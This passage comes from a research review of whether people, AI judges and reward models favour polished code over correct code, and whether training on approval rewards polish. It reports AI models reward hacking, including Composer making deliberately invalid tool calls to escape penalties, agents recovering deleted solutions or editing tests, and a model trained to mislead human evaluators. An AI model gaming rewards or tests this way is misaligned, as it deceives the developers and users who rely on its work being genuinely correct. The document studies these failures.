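Style control subtracts the votes associated with formatting. This makes sense if formatting sways voters without making answers more useful. But suppose one model regularly lists the inputs its function can't handle. The list makes its answers longer, and voters prefer them because the list is useful. The software measures length and lists but not usefulness, so it attributes the wins to style and lowers the model's adjusted rating.

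Some evidence suggests that length partly reflects quality. In the French data, each additional standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers, but by only 6% among longer ones. A preference for length itself could also weaken as answers get longer, but the pattern is easier to explain if very short answers leave out things that people need.

A model in RSI Arena fits this explanation. Its median answer in the first round was 61 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it came last even after style control, 207 points behind the NVIDIA model. After the agent that trained it had seen the votes, its median answer grew to 508 tokens and the gap shrank to 35 points. The adjusted rating is supposed to remove the effect of length, so the longer answers were probably also better. It is also possible that a simple coefficient doesn't fully capture how much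 people dislike a one-line reply.

If the adjustment mainly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven sets of test results, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement in every case. In the broadest comparison, which covered 38 models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the adjustment may do no harm, but it didn't visibly improve agreement. In the first round of RSI Arena, the correlation between people's ratings and test results was also similar with and without style control, at 0.72 and 0.73 respectively.

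The adjustment still changes individual models' ranks greatly. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but the broadest comparison with test results can't confirm that impression because it included neither model.

A direct contest shows how far the two kinds of ranking can diverge. After the second round, the researchers arranged 65 extra comparisons between the NVIDIA model and the best of the agents' models. NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18, but with style control the two had almost the same rating. The adjusted rating therefore attributes the voters' preference to length and formatting. The votes don't measure whether the longer, more formatted answers also served people better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish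 both rankings and run experiments that randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

### Influences that the adjustment leaves in

Style control can also correct too little, and this failure matters more for flawed code. It adjusts only for measured features, so anything else that sways voters still looks like model strength in the ratings.

If equally capable models wrote the two versions of the database function and 65% of voters preferred the tidy one (an invented figure), its advantage in the Bradley–Terry formula would be 0.62. If the tidy version's extra length accounted for 0.20 of that, the remaining 0.42 would come from its clear names, neat layout and false assurance that the username is safe. Because the adjustment has no terms for these features, the software would add the 0.42 to its estimate of the model's strength, raising the model's rating by about 73 points.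 A reward model trained on the same votes could also learn to treat the false assurance as a sign of quality.

Arena operators could adjust for more style features, such as the number of comments or the indentation. These are easy to measure, and including them would remove some of the advantage of polished code. But a comment count treats true and false comments alike, so the adjustment would penalise a model for explaining its code honestly and leave in any extra persuasion a false comment provides. Someone would have to check the code to tell which comments are true.

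Even a long list of features would probably miss something. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict real decisions about software, such as which pull requests maintainers merged and which answers people accepted on Stack Overflow. They used AI to search for measurable features and written criteria, then compared predictions based on these with predictions from a model that also learned directly from the text. Depending on the task, the features and criteria missed between 8% and 28% of the predictable preference. What they missed could include good engineering judgement that is hard to put into words, not just polish. But an arena that adjusts for four features of the surrounding prose measures far less than these researchers did.

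## Whether automated judges and reward models share the weakness

Collecting human votes and reviews is slow, so developers often have an AI model do the judging. An automated judge is a model prompted to assess whether code is correct or which of two answers is better. A reward model gives each answer a score, which developers use to pick the best of several answers or to train another model. Many reward models learn from human ratings, including arena votes, and could pick up whatever sways those raters. Some code has no reviewer other than an AI model, including many of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined.

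Models are also easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can make many versions of a program that look different but give the same output for every input, and have a model judge each one. The model can start afresh with each version, whereas a person who found a bug in the first would remember it when judging the second.

### Six changes that should not matter

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) used 2,000 programs that people had written for beginners' programming contests. Each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) had 200 correct programs and 200 that gave wrong answers. The researchers deleted all the comments, then made six altered versions of each program without changing what it did.

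Four of the alterations added comments. One comment called the program "correct code", one said an expert had written it, one said a beginner had, and one misdescribed what the code did. The fifth alteration replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth added a function that the program never used.

Six general-purpose models judged the programs: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model read the task and the program, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict, without tests or a reference solution. The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the models accepted, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

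| Version | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Misleading description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
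| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Adding the comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate by 12 percentage points and Claude's by 15. Both models also accepted more of the correct programs. The comment made GPT-4o more lenient (c fell from −0.34 to −0.70) but no worse at telling good code from bad (d′ was 1.36 before the comment and 1.44 after it). The Llama models' verdicts shifted more, by an average of 25 points for the larger model and 29 for the smaller. In a separate check of two models specialised for code, one of them, CodeLlama 34B, accepted 79% of the wrong Python programs without the comment and 98% with it.

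The misleading description instead made the models reject far more correct code. In one published example, the judge treated the false comment as fact and based its argument on it. With the "correct code" comment, a judge sometimes reasoned soundly about a faulty program but still judged it correct.

The result for random names is the hardest to explain by a preference for polish, because such names make code uglier yet made the judges more lenient in 80% of the comparisons across models and languages. In a follow-up with Gemini, random names of two or more letters raised acceptance, and longer ones raised it further. Moon and colleagues cite Hofmeister's experiment on names as a reason to think people may react differently.

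Making programs longer seems to have a similar effect. Adding one unused function did not shift the verdicts in a consistent direction, but with eight, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%. The eight functions made the programs more than five times as long.

These results show that features irrelevant to correctness sway automated judges, but they don't show that neatness does, because none of the six changes tidied the layout or added an accurate docstring. The "correct code" comment is the closest to the false assurance in the database function, but it is much cruder. There was also no version with a neutral comment, so part of each effect could come from the presence of any comment.

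The models are old too, and a stronger one may rely less on such hints because it can work out the answer. But newer models can still be very lenient towards plausible text. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether comments on real pull requests were technically right, and let them search the project for evidence. GLM-5.3, the best of the general-purpose models, accepted 99% of the sound comments but also 79% of the unsound ones. Most of the unsound comments were real ones that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing a "not". They did not vary how polished the comments were, so the test does not show what caused the leniency.

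### Asking the judge to write tests first

Moon's team also tried to reduce the bias by having Gemini write at least three test cases from the task description, then use them to judge the Python programs. This roughly halved the average shift on wrong programs, from 8.4 points to 4.1, but lowered it only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The "correct code" comment still raised the false-acceptance rate by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the original instructions.

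The remedy also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%. One likely reason is that the model never ran any code. It had to reason about what the program would do with each input, and a comment can influence that reasoning as easily as it can influence a verdict. If the researchers had run the tests, all the variants of a program would have produced the same results.

### Reward models for code

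*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether reward models score style above substance. GPT-4o answered each coding problem several times, and automated tests were used to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in plain text and as a short summary, which gave three levels of presentation. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher. Comparisons are hard when the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted, and easy when the correct answer is.

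The table shows the share of the coding comparisons that each of five models passed. Guessing would score 50%. The last three models share a base model and differ in their training data or method.

| Reward model | Wrong answer has more style | Equal style | Correct answer has more style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 30.7% | 56.9% | 75.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 48.5% | 60.5% | 69.0% |
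| Trained on arena votes | 15.5% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| Trained on Nectar | 55.4% | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| Trained on Nectar, using DPO | 19.9% | 52.9% | 85.1% |

The model trained on arena votes chose the more elaborate answer about 84% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct. When the two answers were equal in style, it was about as accurate as chance. Skywork-Reward, the best model across all subjects, did little better on code. It chose the more elaborate answer 76% of the time when that answer was correct and 69% of the time when it was wrong.

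"Style" in this test includes more than formatting. One published problem asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14. The short version says only that it uses `round`, but the longer versions add that `round` "matches the requirement", which is false. A reward model that prefers a longer version may be responding to this false claim rather than to length or layout. The tidy database function has the same ambiguity.

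Reward models have improved since then. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeScaler* that a newer Skywork model passed 73.6% of the coding comparisons overall, compared with 54.5% for the 2024 version. Their model, also called CodeScaler, passed 76.9%. Across all subjects, which also include chat, mathematics and safety, the gap between easy and hard comparisons was 42 points for the old Skywork model, 25 for the new one and 21 for CodeScaler. Style still has a sizeable influence, but it no longer outweighs correctness in most comparisons. Specialising in code is not enough to produce this improvement, since AceCodeRM-7B, also built for code, passed only 66.9% of the coding comparisons.

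CodeScaler learned from test results instead of votes, using pairs of programs in which one passed every test and the other failed at least one. Given a correct and an incorrect solution from its developers' training records, it scored the correct one higher 88% of the time. The highest-scoring solution in a group was still wrong about one time in five, though some groups may have had no correct solution. Zhu and colleagues also worried that a reward model might give high scores to plausible code that isn't valid Python, so they filtered such code out before scoring.

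Progress on correctness does not necessarily extend to security. *Themis* (2026) tested existing reward models on several qualities of code and found that their scores for security and efficiency were often no better than random. Its own models, trained to score these qualities, did much better. An older reward model could not reliably penalise the security hole in the database function, so any bias towards the docstring could decide the score.

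### Length matters more than formatting

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models develop a preference for style. They trained models of several sizes on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using the site's votes to mark the better answer. They measured how strongly style correlated with the voters' choices and with the models' predictions. Length correlated more strongly with both than did Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. This agrees with the arena estimates from 2024, in which length had by far the largest coefficient.

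The models also relied on style more than the voters did. Early in training, one model matched the voters' choice on 82% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. More training and larger models reduced this reliance.

A reward model can exaggerate a human tendency. Suppose voters prefer the longer answer 65% of the time (an invented figure), perhaps because longer answers are often more complete. A model that cannot yet recognise a good answer will make the fewest mistakes in predicting their votes if it always chooses the longer one. This turns a mild human preference, which may not even be a bias, into a fixed rule. The strength of a reward model's bias is therefore a poor guide to how biased the voters were.

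Wang and colleagues tested their models against several sets of preferences, with and without a statistical adjustment for style. The adjustment made a large difference for arena votes and GPT-4 ratings, but hardly any for ratings by trained experts who followed written guidelines. Careful instructions may reduce the influence of style on human raters, though these ratings covered answers in general, not code reviews.

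### What the models can suggest about people

If a reward model trained on human votes favours style, that does not show that the preference came from the voters, because the training method can evidently create or remove it. In the RM-Bench results, the model trained on arena votes strongly favoured elaborate answers, while the one trained on Nectar, a collection of AI feedback, slightly favoured plain ones. But a model trained on the same Nectar data with a different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), favoured elaborate answers as strongly as the model trained on votes.

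Comparisons of models and people on the same code also find that their preferences differ. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 judges and reward models could predict which of two AI outputs a real developer had chosen. They used about 500 choices each for chat answers, code completions and edits. The best models were only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, even after the researchers discarded cases in which a judge changed its choice when the order of the options was swapped. People did not fully agree with each other either. On a sample of 30 choices in each setting, the majority of a group of annotators matched the original developer 67% to 83% of the time.

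The researchers then estimated how much weight the models and the developers gave to various qualities. In chat, the models gave more weight than the developers to explanations of the code. For completions and edits, the developers gave more weight than the models to clear, explicit code. Model judgments could therefore overstate how much fluent explanations sway people and understate how much neat code does. However, these weights reflect preferences rather than judgments of correctness.

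Results on models are best treated as hypotheses about human reviewers. The "correct code" comment raised GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate by 12 points, and it is worth testing whether it has a similar effect on people. Kaufman's experiment with programmers was too small to rule out an effect of that size from comments. The comment might instead make experienced reviewers suspicious of a stranger's program.

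## Whether training on approval rewards polish

A bias in a judge matters more once developers use the judge's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings, usually by way of a reward model. If reviewers rate neat code higher whether or not it works, a model trained on their ratings should write code that is neater as well as better, or perhaps only neater. This argument is easy to put into numbers, but there is little direct evidence that it describes real coding models, and in the best-known experiment the trained model's faulty code became messier.

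### Picking the best of 16 programs

The simplest way to use approval is to have a model write 16 programs for the same task and keep the one that reviewers like most. Suppose each program has a correctness score C, such as the share of inputs it handles properly, and a polish score P that has nothing to do with C. Both count standard deviations above or below the model's average. Reviewers' approval is then

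approval = C + w × P

where w is the weight they give to polish. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If w is zero, approval is the same thing as correctness, so picking the most approved program raises correctness by 1.77. Otherwise approval also varies with polish. Its standard deviation is √(1 + w²) and its correlation with correctness is 1/√(1 + w²), which gives

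gain in correctness = 1.77 / √(1 + w²)

If reviewers weigh polish as much as correctness, the gain in correctness is 1.25. Picking the best of only six programs by correctness alone would do about as well, so the reviewers' taste for polish in effect wastes ten of the 16 attempts. Polish also rises by 1.25, so approval rises by 2.50. Treating that whole rise as a gain in correctness would overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

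The table shows the average gains under various invented assumptions. All are in the original standard deviations.

| Assumption | Gain in correctness | Gain in polish |
|---|---|---|
| Polish has no weight | 1.77 | 0 |
| Half the weight of correctness | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Equal weight | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Twice the weight | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Equal weight, but polish varies a fifth as much | 1.73 | 0.07 |
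| Equal weight, but correctness varies a fifth as much | 0.07 | 1.73 |
| Equal weight, correlation of 0.5 between the two | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Twice the weight, correlation of −0.6 | −0.22 | 1.53 |

The argument that training on approval rewards polish is much weaker if polish soon reaches a ceiling. Once a model indents every program perfectly, indentation can't affect which program raters prefer, and training goes back to selecting almost entirely for correctness. Layout and naming probably have a ceiling, but comments may not, since a model can always add another reassuring sentence. The argument is also weaker if polish and correctness improve together, as they would if both came from the same skill.

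In most of these cases, reviewers' preference for polish makes correctness improve more slowly, but it still improves. Correctness falls only if polish comes at its expense and reviewers care more about polish. Such a trade-off is plausible, since Zhong and colleagues found that models solved slightly fewer problems when they also had to follow instructions that were largely about style.

Hard tasks are a more ordinary danger. If the model can't solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong and differ little in correctness, so the reviewers can only pick the one that looks best.

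Reviewers' preference for polish is worse than their random mistakes because real training repeats the selection many times. In a single choice, both make the result depend less on the quality of the code. But random mistakes don't consistently favour any feature that a model could learn to produce. Polish is a property of the program itself, so a model that gets approval for a long docstring can write more of them.

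The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding agent in Cursor's AI code editor, describes a version of the hard-task problem caused by how training rewards are scaled. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail their tests, but two get a bonus of 0.02 for style. After the division, the two with the bonus score +1 and the other two score −1. The scores would be the same if two attempts had passed with a reward of 1 and two had failed with a reward of 0. The model would therefore learn as much from a trivial difference in style as from the difference between working and broken code. Cursor left out the division for this reason. Without it, the style bonus in this example has a fiftieth of the influence that passing the tests has.

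### A model trained to pass two easy tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could raise approval without raising correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For the programming part, they used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate sample solutions to algorithm puzzles from the APPS collection, which has an average of 34 tests per puzzle. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

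The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem, counting a test as simple if many of the original model's programs passed it. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts that people later gave, which was slightly lower than the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

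Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, then judged programs by the original model and the trained one. The researchers had hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a practice round. Each student had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. They did not know which model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. Students earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

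Training raised approval by 14.3 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The students' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time for the original model and 45.7% of the time for the trained one. On problems that both models got wrong, the students accepted the original model's answer 29.6% of the time and the trained model's answer 47.9% of the time.

The students' approval rate and error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval must have gone to programs that didn't work. In signal detection terms, the students became more lenient and worse at telling good code from bad, with d′ falling by roughly half a point.

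The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original's, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten did worse on the trained model's programs, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The researchers also trained a version on all the tests and had people judge its programs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than with the two-test reward. So the problem probably came from the weak reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

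### The faulty programs were less polished

The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the original model's. They had fewer helper functions and a higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program.

In one example, the original model put the main decision in a short function called `check`, and the students quickly saw what was wrong with it. The trained model's program for the same problem used nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. The students couldn't follow its logic, so they relied on their own tests, and the program passed all of them. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the original model's program, which the students had rejected, passed 58.3%.

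The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

The study shows that approval and correctness can diverge, but polish can't be the reason, because the reward came from running two tests whose results don't depend on variable names or layout. If readability played any part in misleading the students, it was because the code became harder to read. That fits the bug hunts described earlier, in which people found more faults in tidy code. However, the researchers didn't vary readability separately, and a program that passes every simple test would probably fool people who rely on simple tests even if it were easy to read.

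The experiment didn't test whether training on approval rewards polish, but it makes the idea more believable. The model learned to do well on what people check and gained nothing from the rest. If reviewers judged by appearance instead of by two quick tests, the same process could push a model towards code that looks good.

### Criticism of the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study and reran part of it in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They focused mainly on a parallel experiment in which the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They found that the training software cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not see the story. These conditions accidentally recreated the hard-task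 case, because a model that can't learn to be right can raise its reward only by sounding right.

When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, and asked it to reason before answering, training raised its accuracy to over 70%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the particular model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

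Chandna and colleagues have a weaker case against the programming experiment. The software limited both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens. About 30% of the descriptions were longer than that and lost their endings. The limit on programs could also have encouraged dense code, since a program that ran over would be cut off and fail. That might explain the missing helper functions better than any tendency to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues think this could plausibly be part of the explanation, but they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming training or either of the human studies, so nobody has yet replicated or refuted the programming result.

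The version trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same limits, yet it misled people much less. The limits alone therefore probably don't explain the rise in false acceptance, although they may well explain the style of the code.

In a reply published with the critique, members of Wen's team say that popular training software often cuts off text, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may face the same problem. They also say that they deliberately made the reward flawed to imitate judges who lack the time to check everything, and that they never asked the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They call the study a "model organism", an example of a problem that researchers create to study it.

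A commenter on the version of the critique posted to the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, objects that the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and that other researchers have cited it that way. The objection is fair, and for the programming part it doesn't depend on the missing text. The programming reward used neither human ratings nor a model of them. Two tests that predict human verdicts are a reasonable substitute in a laboratory, but companies don't usually do RLHF that way.

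### Training on accepted suggestions

Some companies do train on whether users accept code. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

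0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible follow-up edits. Cursor releases a new version and collects users' responses to it within about two hours, then trains on them.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. GitHub reports similar changes for a competing product in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

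| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, acceptance rates rose by about a quarter, but users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Withholding suggestions that users would have rejected could produce this result by itself. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the higher rate is not evidence that the accepted code was more correct or more polished.

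Accepting a suggestion is a very quick judgement, like voting in Copilot Arena. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open project that imitates Cursor's method. The project records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. The reward can therefore reflect only what a programmer sees at a glance, which could include polish but also includes whether the suggestion matches what the programmer was about to type.

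Cursor uses slower signals for Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version about five hours later. The trained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

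Composer also found ways to raise its reward without writing better code. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it wouldn't be penalized for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

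Both tricks exploit the rules for which attempts count, and neither involves polish. They suggest that a model trained on user responses will increase its reward in whatever way is easiest. Making code prettier is one way, but avoiding the test altogether may be easier.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a safeguard, because people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated environment. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better. Much of the argument depends on that condition. This kind of reward should be good at penalising obvious faults, since users will soon complain about an edit that crashes the program. But a user would keep the tidy database function without complaining, and because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, the reward would arrive long before an attacker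 exploited the function.

### Why models write too many comments

GitHub's *The road to better completions* comes closest to describing training that inflated polish. It reports that early versions of GitHub's code-completion model learned during reinforcement learning to write longer completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developers intended. It responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

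However, GitHub describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness without saying that they came from users. Quality includes whether the code follows the project's style. GitHub also uses an AI judge to score completions on the same three criteria when it evaluates a model. If a similar judge supplied the reward, the extra comments may have reflected its preferences rather than those of programmers. Mittal and colleagues found that models give more weight to explanations of code than developers do, at least in chat.

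Training for user acceptance seems to have pushed Copilot away from polish. GitHub designed the original version to maximise its acceptance rate, and later came to think that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that finishes a line is easy to check and hard to get wrong, and it has little room for polish. GitHub now also counts how many characters users accept and keep. That removes the advantage of short suggestions, but a superfluous comment that nobody deletes would presumably count too.

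Cursor also had trouble with comments while training Composer 2. The model started leaving long chains of reasoning in them, and Cursor says it adds rewards to correct unwanted habits like this when they appear. Cursor was penalising long thinking at the time, so the model may have done some of its thinking in comments instead, although the report doesn't give a cause. The comments probably weren't there to impress anyone. A rise in comments during training can therefore have causes other than a judge who likes comments.

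Jackson and colleagues mention another habit that looks like polish. A model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to score better on an automatic measure of complexity. Dividing code into functions normally helps readers, but a dozen two-line functions can be harder to follow than one 24-line function. The model learned this habit from the automatic measure, with no reviewer involved.

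Studies that train a model directly on reviewers' approval of code and then measure polish and correctness separately are hard to find. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer code that was more correct, secure, efficient or concise, among other things. They defined all of these preferences by measurable properties of programs, so the results don't show what code people would approve. In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) reports that the coding company Augment improved its completion model as much as doubling its size would have, by learning from what programmers do in their editors. This supports the idea that such behaviour contains useful information, but it doesn't separate the information about correctness from the information about appearance.

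### Rewards from tests

An alternative to training on approval is to reward a model when its code passes tests, which puts no weight on polish. But tests have weaknesses too, and models learn to exploit them during training.

Some tests accept wrong programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined programs that earned a reward although a further check marked them as wrong. An audit with human adjudication confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong (margin of error 36% to 61%). Zhang stresses that such errors are not like random noise, because a test suite that misses a fault misses it every time. A model can therefore learn to rely on the gap, just as it could learn to rely on a reviewer's fondness for comments. The gaps in tests are partly predictable, which gives tests a practical advantage over reviewers. A lightweight inspection of the tests before training gave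 a good indication of which tasks would reward the most wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Other tests reject correct programs, for instance because they accept only one way of fixing a bug. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used for training agents, and found that 55% of those judged had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the originals.

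Agents can also cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of tasks in which an agent can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports subtler methods. Cursor created training tasks by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the agent to write it again, with the project's tests as the reward. In one case, the agent found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the declaration of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing library. The code may have been correct, but the agent had recovered part of the solution instead of working it out.

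A program's appearance can affect whether people approve of it but not whether it passes tests, so a wrong program that gets through weak tests may be neat or ugly. The programs written by Wen's model became harder to read while passing the tests that counted. Even when an untidy program works, it is a poor result for a team that has to maintain it.

Developers have therefore been supplementing tests with other signals. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, argue that passing all the tests is weak evidence of how well an agent worked along the way, and they add a reward model that scores the work against criteria written by people. *SWE-RM* (2025) also argues for scoring an agent's work without running the tests, because a graded score can distinguish between attempts that would get the same pass or fail result. Scale Labs has an agent study a project and write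 a list of criteria for the change, then grades each patch against the list. When one patch passes the real tests and another fails, the passing one gets the higher grade about 89% of the time. The grades also reveal faults that the tests miss.

Graders like these read code, so polish may sway them in a way that it can't sway tests. A grader that agrees with the tests 89% of the time could still favour neat patches in the other 11%, and training would then push the model towards such patches. Specific criteria should help, since "rejects an empty username" leaves less room for a general impression than "is of high quality".

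The companies' accounts suggest that recent coding models learn from a mixture of signals. Cursor says that Composer 2's reward depended on correctness, brevity and sound engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. For Composer 2.5, it combined tests with short written hints inserted where the model had made a mistake, such as a lapse in style. GitHub trains its next-edit model using a large AI model that grades whether an edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, to match human style and preferences in pull requests, follow instructions, and keep running tests until they passed.

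All of these deliberately reward polish to some extent, because people want readable code, but developers can tell how much more easily in some cases than in others. When style has its own reward, developers set the weight and can reduce it. When style is rewarded through people's preferences among pull requests, developers have to estimate how much it affected the reviewers' choices.

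## How an evaluation can separate polish from correctness

An experiment can measure the effects of polish and correctness separately by giving reviewers correct and flawed programs, each in a plain and a polished version. Votes and merge records don't allow this separation. Existing studies have dealt with many of the practical difficulties of running such an experiment.

### Four versions of each program

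An evaluation first needs programs that certainly work. Where security matters, passing ordinary tests is not enough. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that attacks in the BaxBench benchmark succeed against about half of the server programs that function correctly. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted vulnerability repair, therefore scores each repair both by unit tests and by whether an exploit still works. An expert should also read the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues did this for eight AI-written patches that had already passed tests designed to expose the vulnerability.

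The researchers then put a fault into a copy of each correct program. For the database function, the correct plain version could be:

```python
def f(c,u):
    q="SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return c.execute(q,(u,)).fetchall()
```

The correct version passes the name to the database separately from the query, while the flawed version joins the two. The polished versions of both have the same layout, descriptive names and docstring.

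In the basic experiment, comments should cover only what the correct and flawed versions share, such as the purpose of the function and its arguments. A comment like "Passes the name separately from the query" would be true in the correct version but would falsely reassure readers of the flawed one, where an accurate comment would reveal the flaw.

The plain and polished versions in each pair must also behave identically. If only the layout changed, a parser can confirm that the instructions are the same. If the polishing involved splitting code into functions, the researchers can run both versions on thousands of generated inputs, including some that trigger the bug, and compare the results. These checks matter most when an AI model does the polishing, because it may also fix the bug without reporting it.

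Seeded faults may differ from the mistakes that models make themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. These bugs were generally more severe and harder for people to find than bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's unaltered code. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the comparison included only bugs that a rater had already found. To get more natural faults, researchers could collect programs that a model got wrong and have an expert repair each one with the smallest possible change.

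### Assigning and running the reviews

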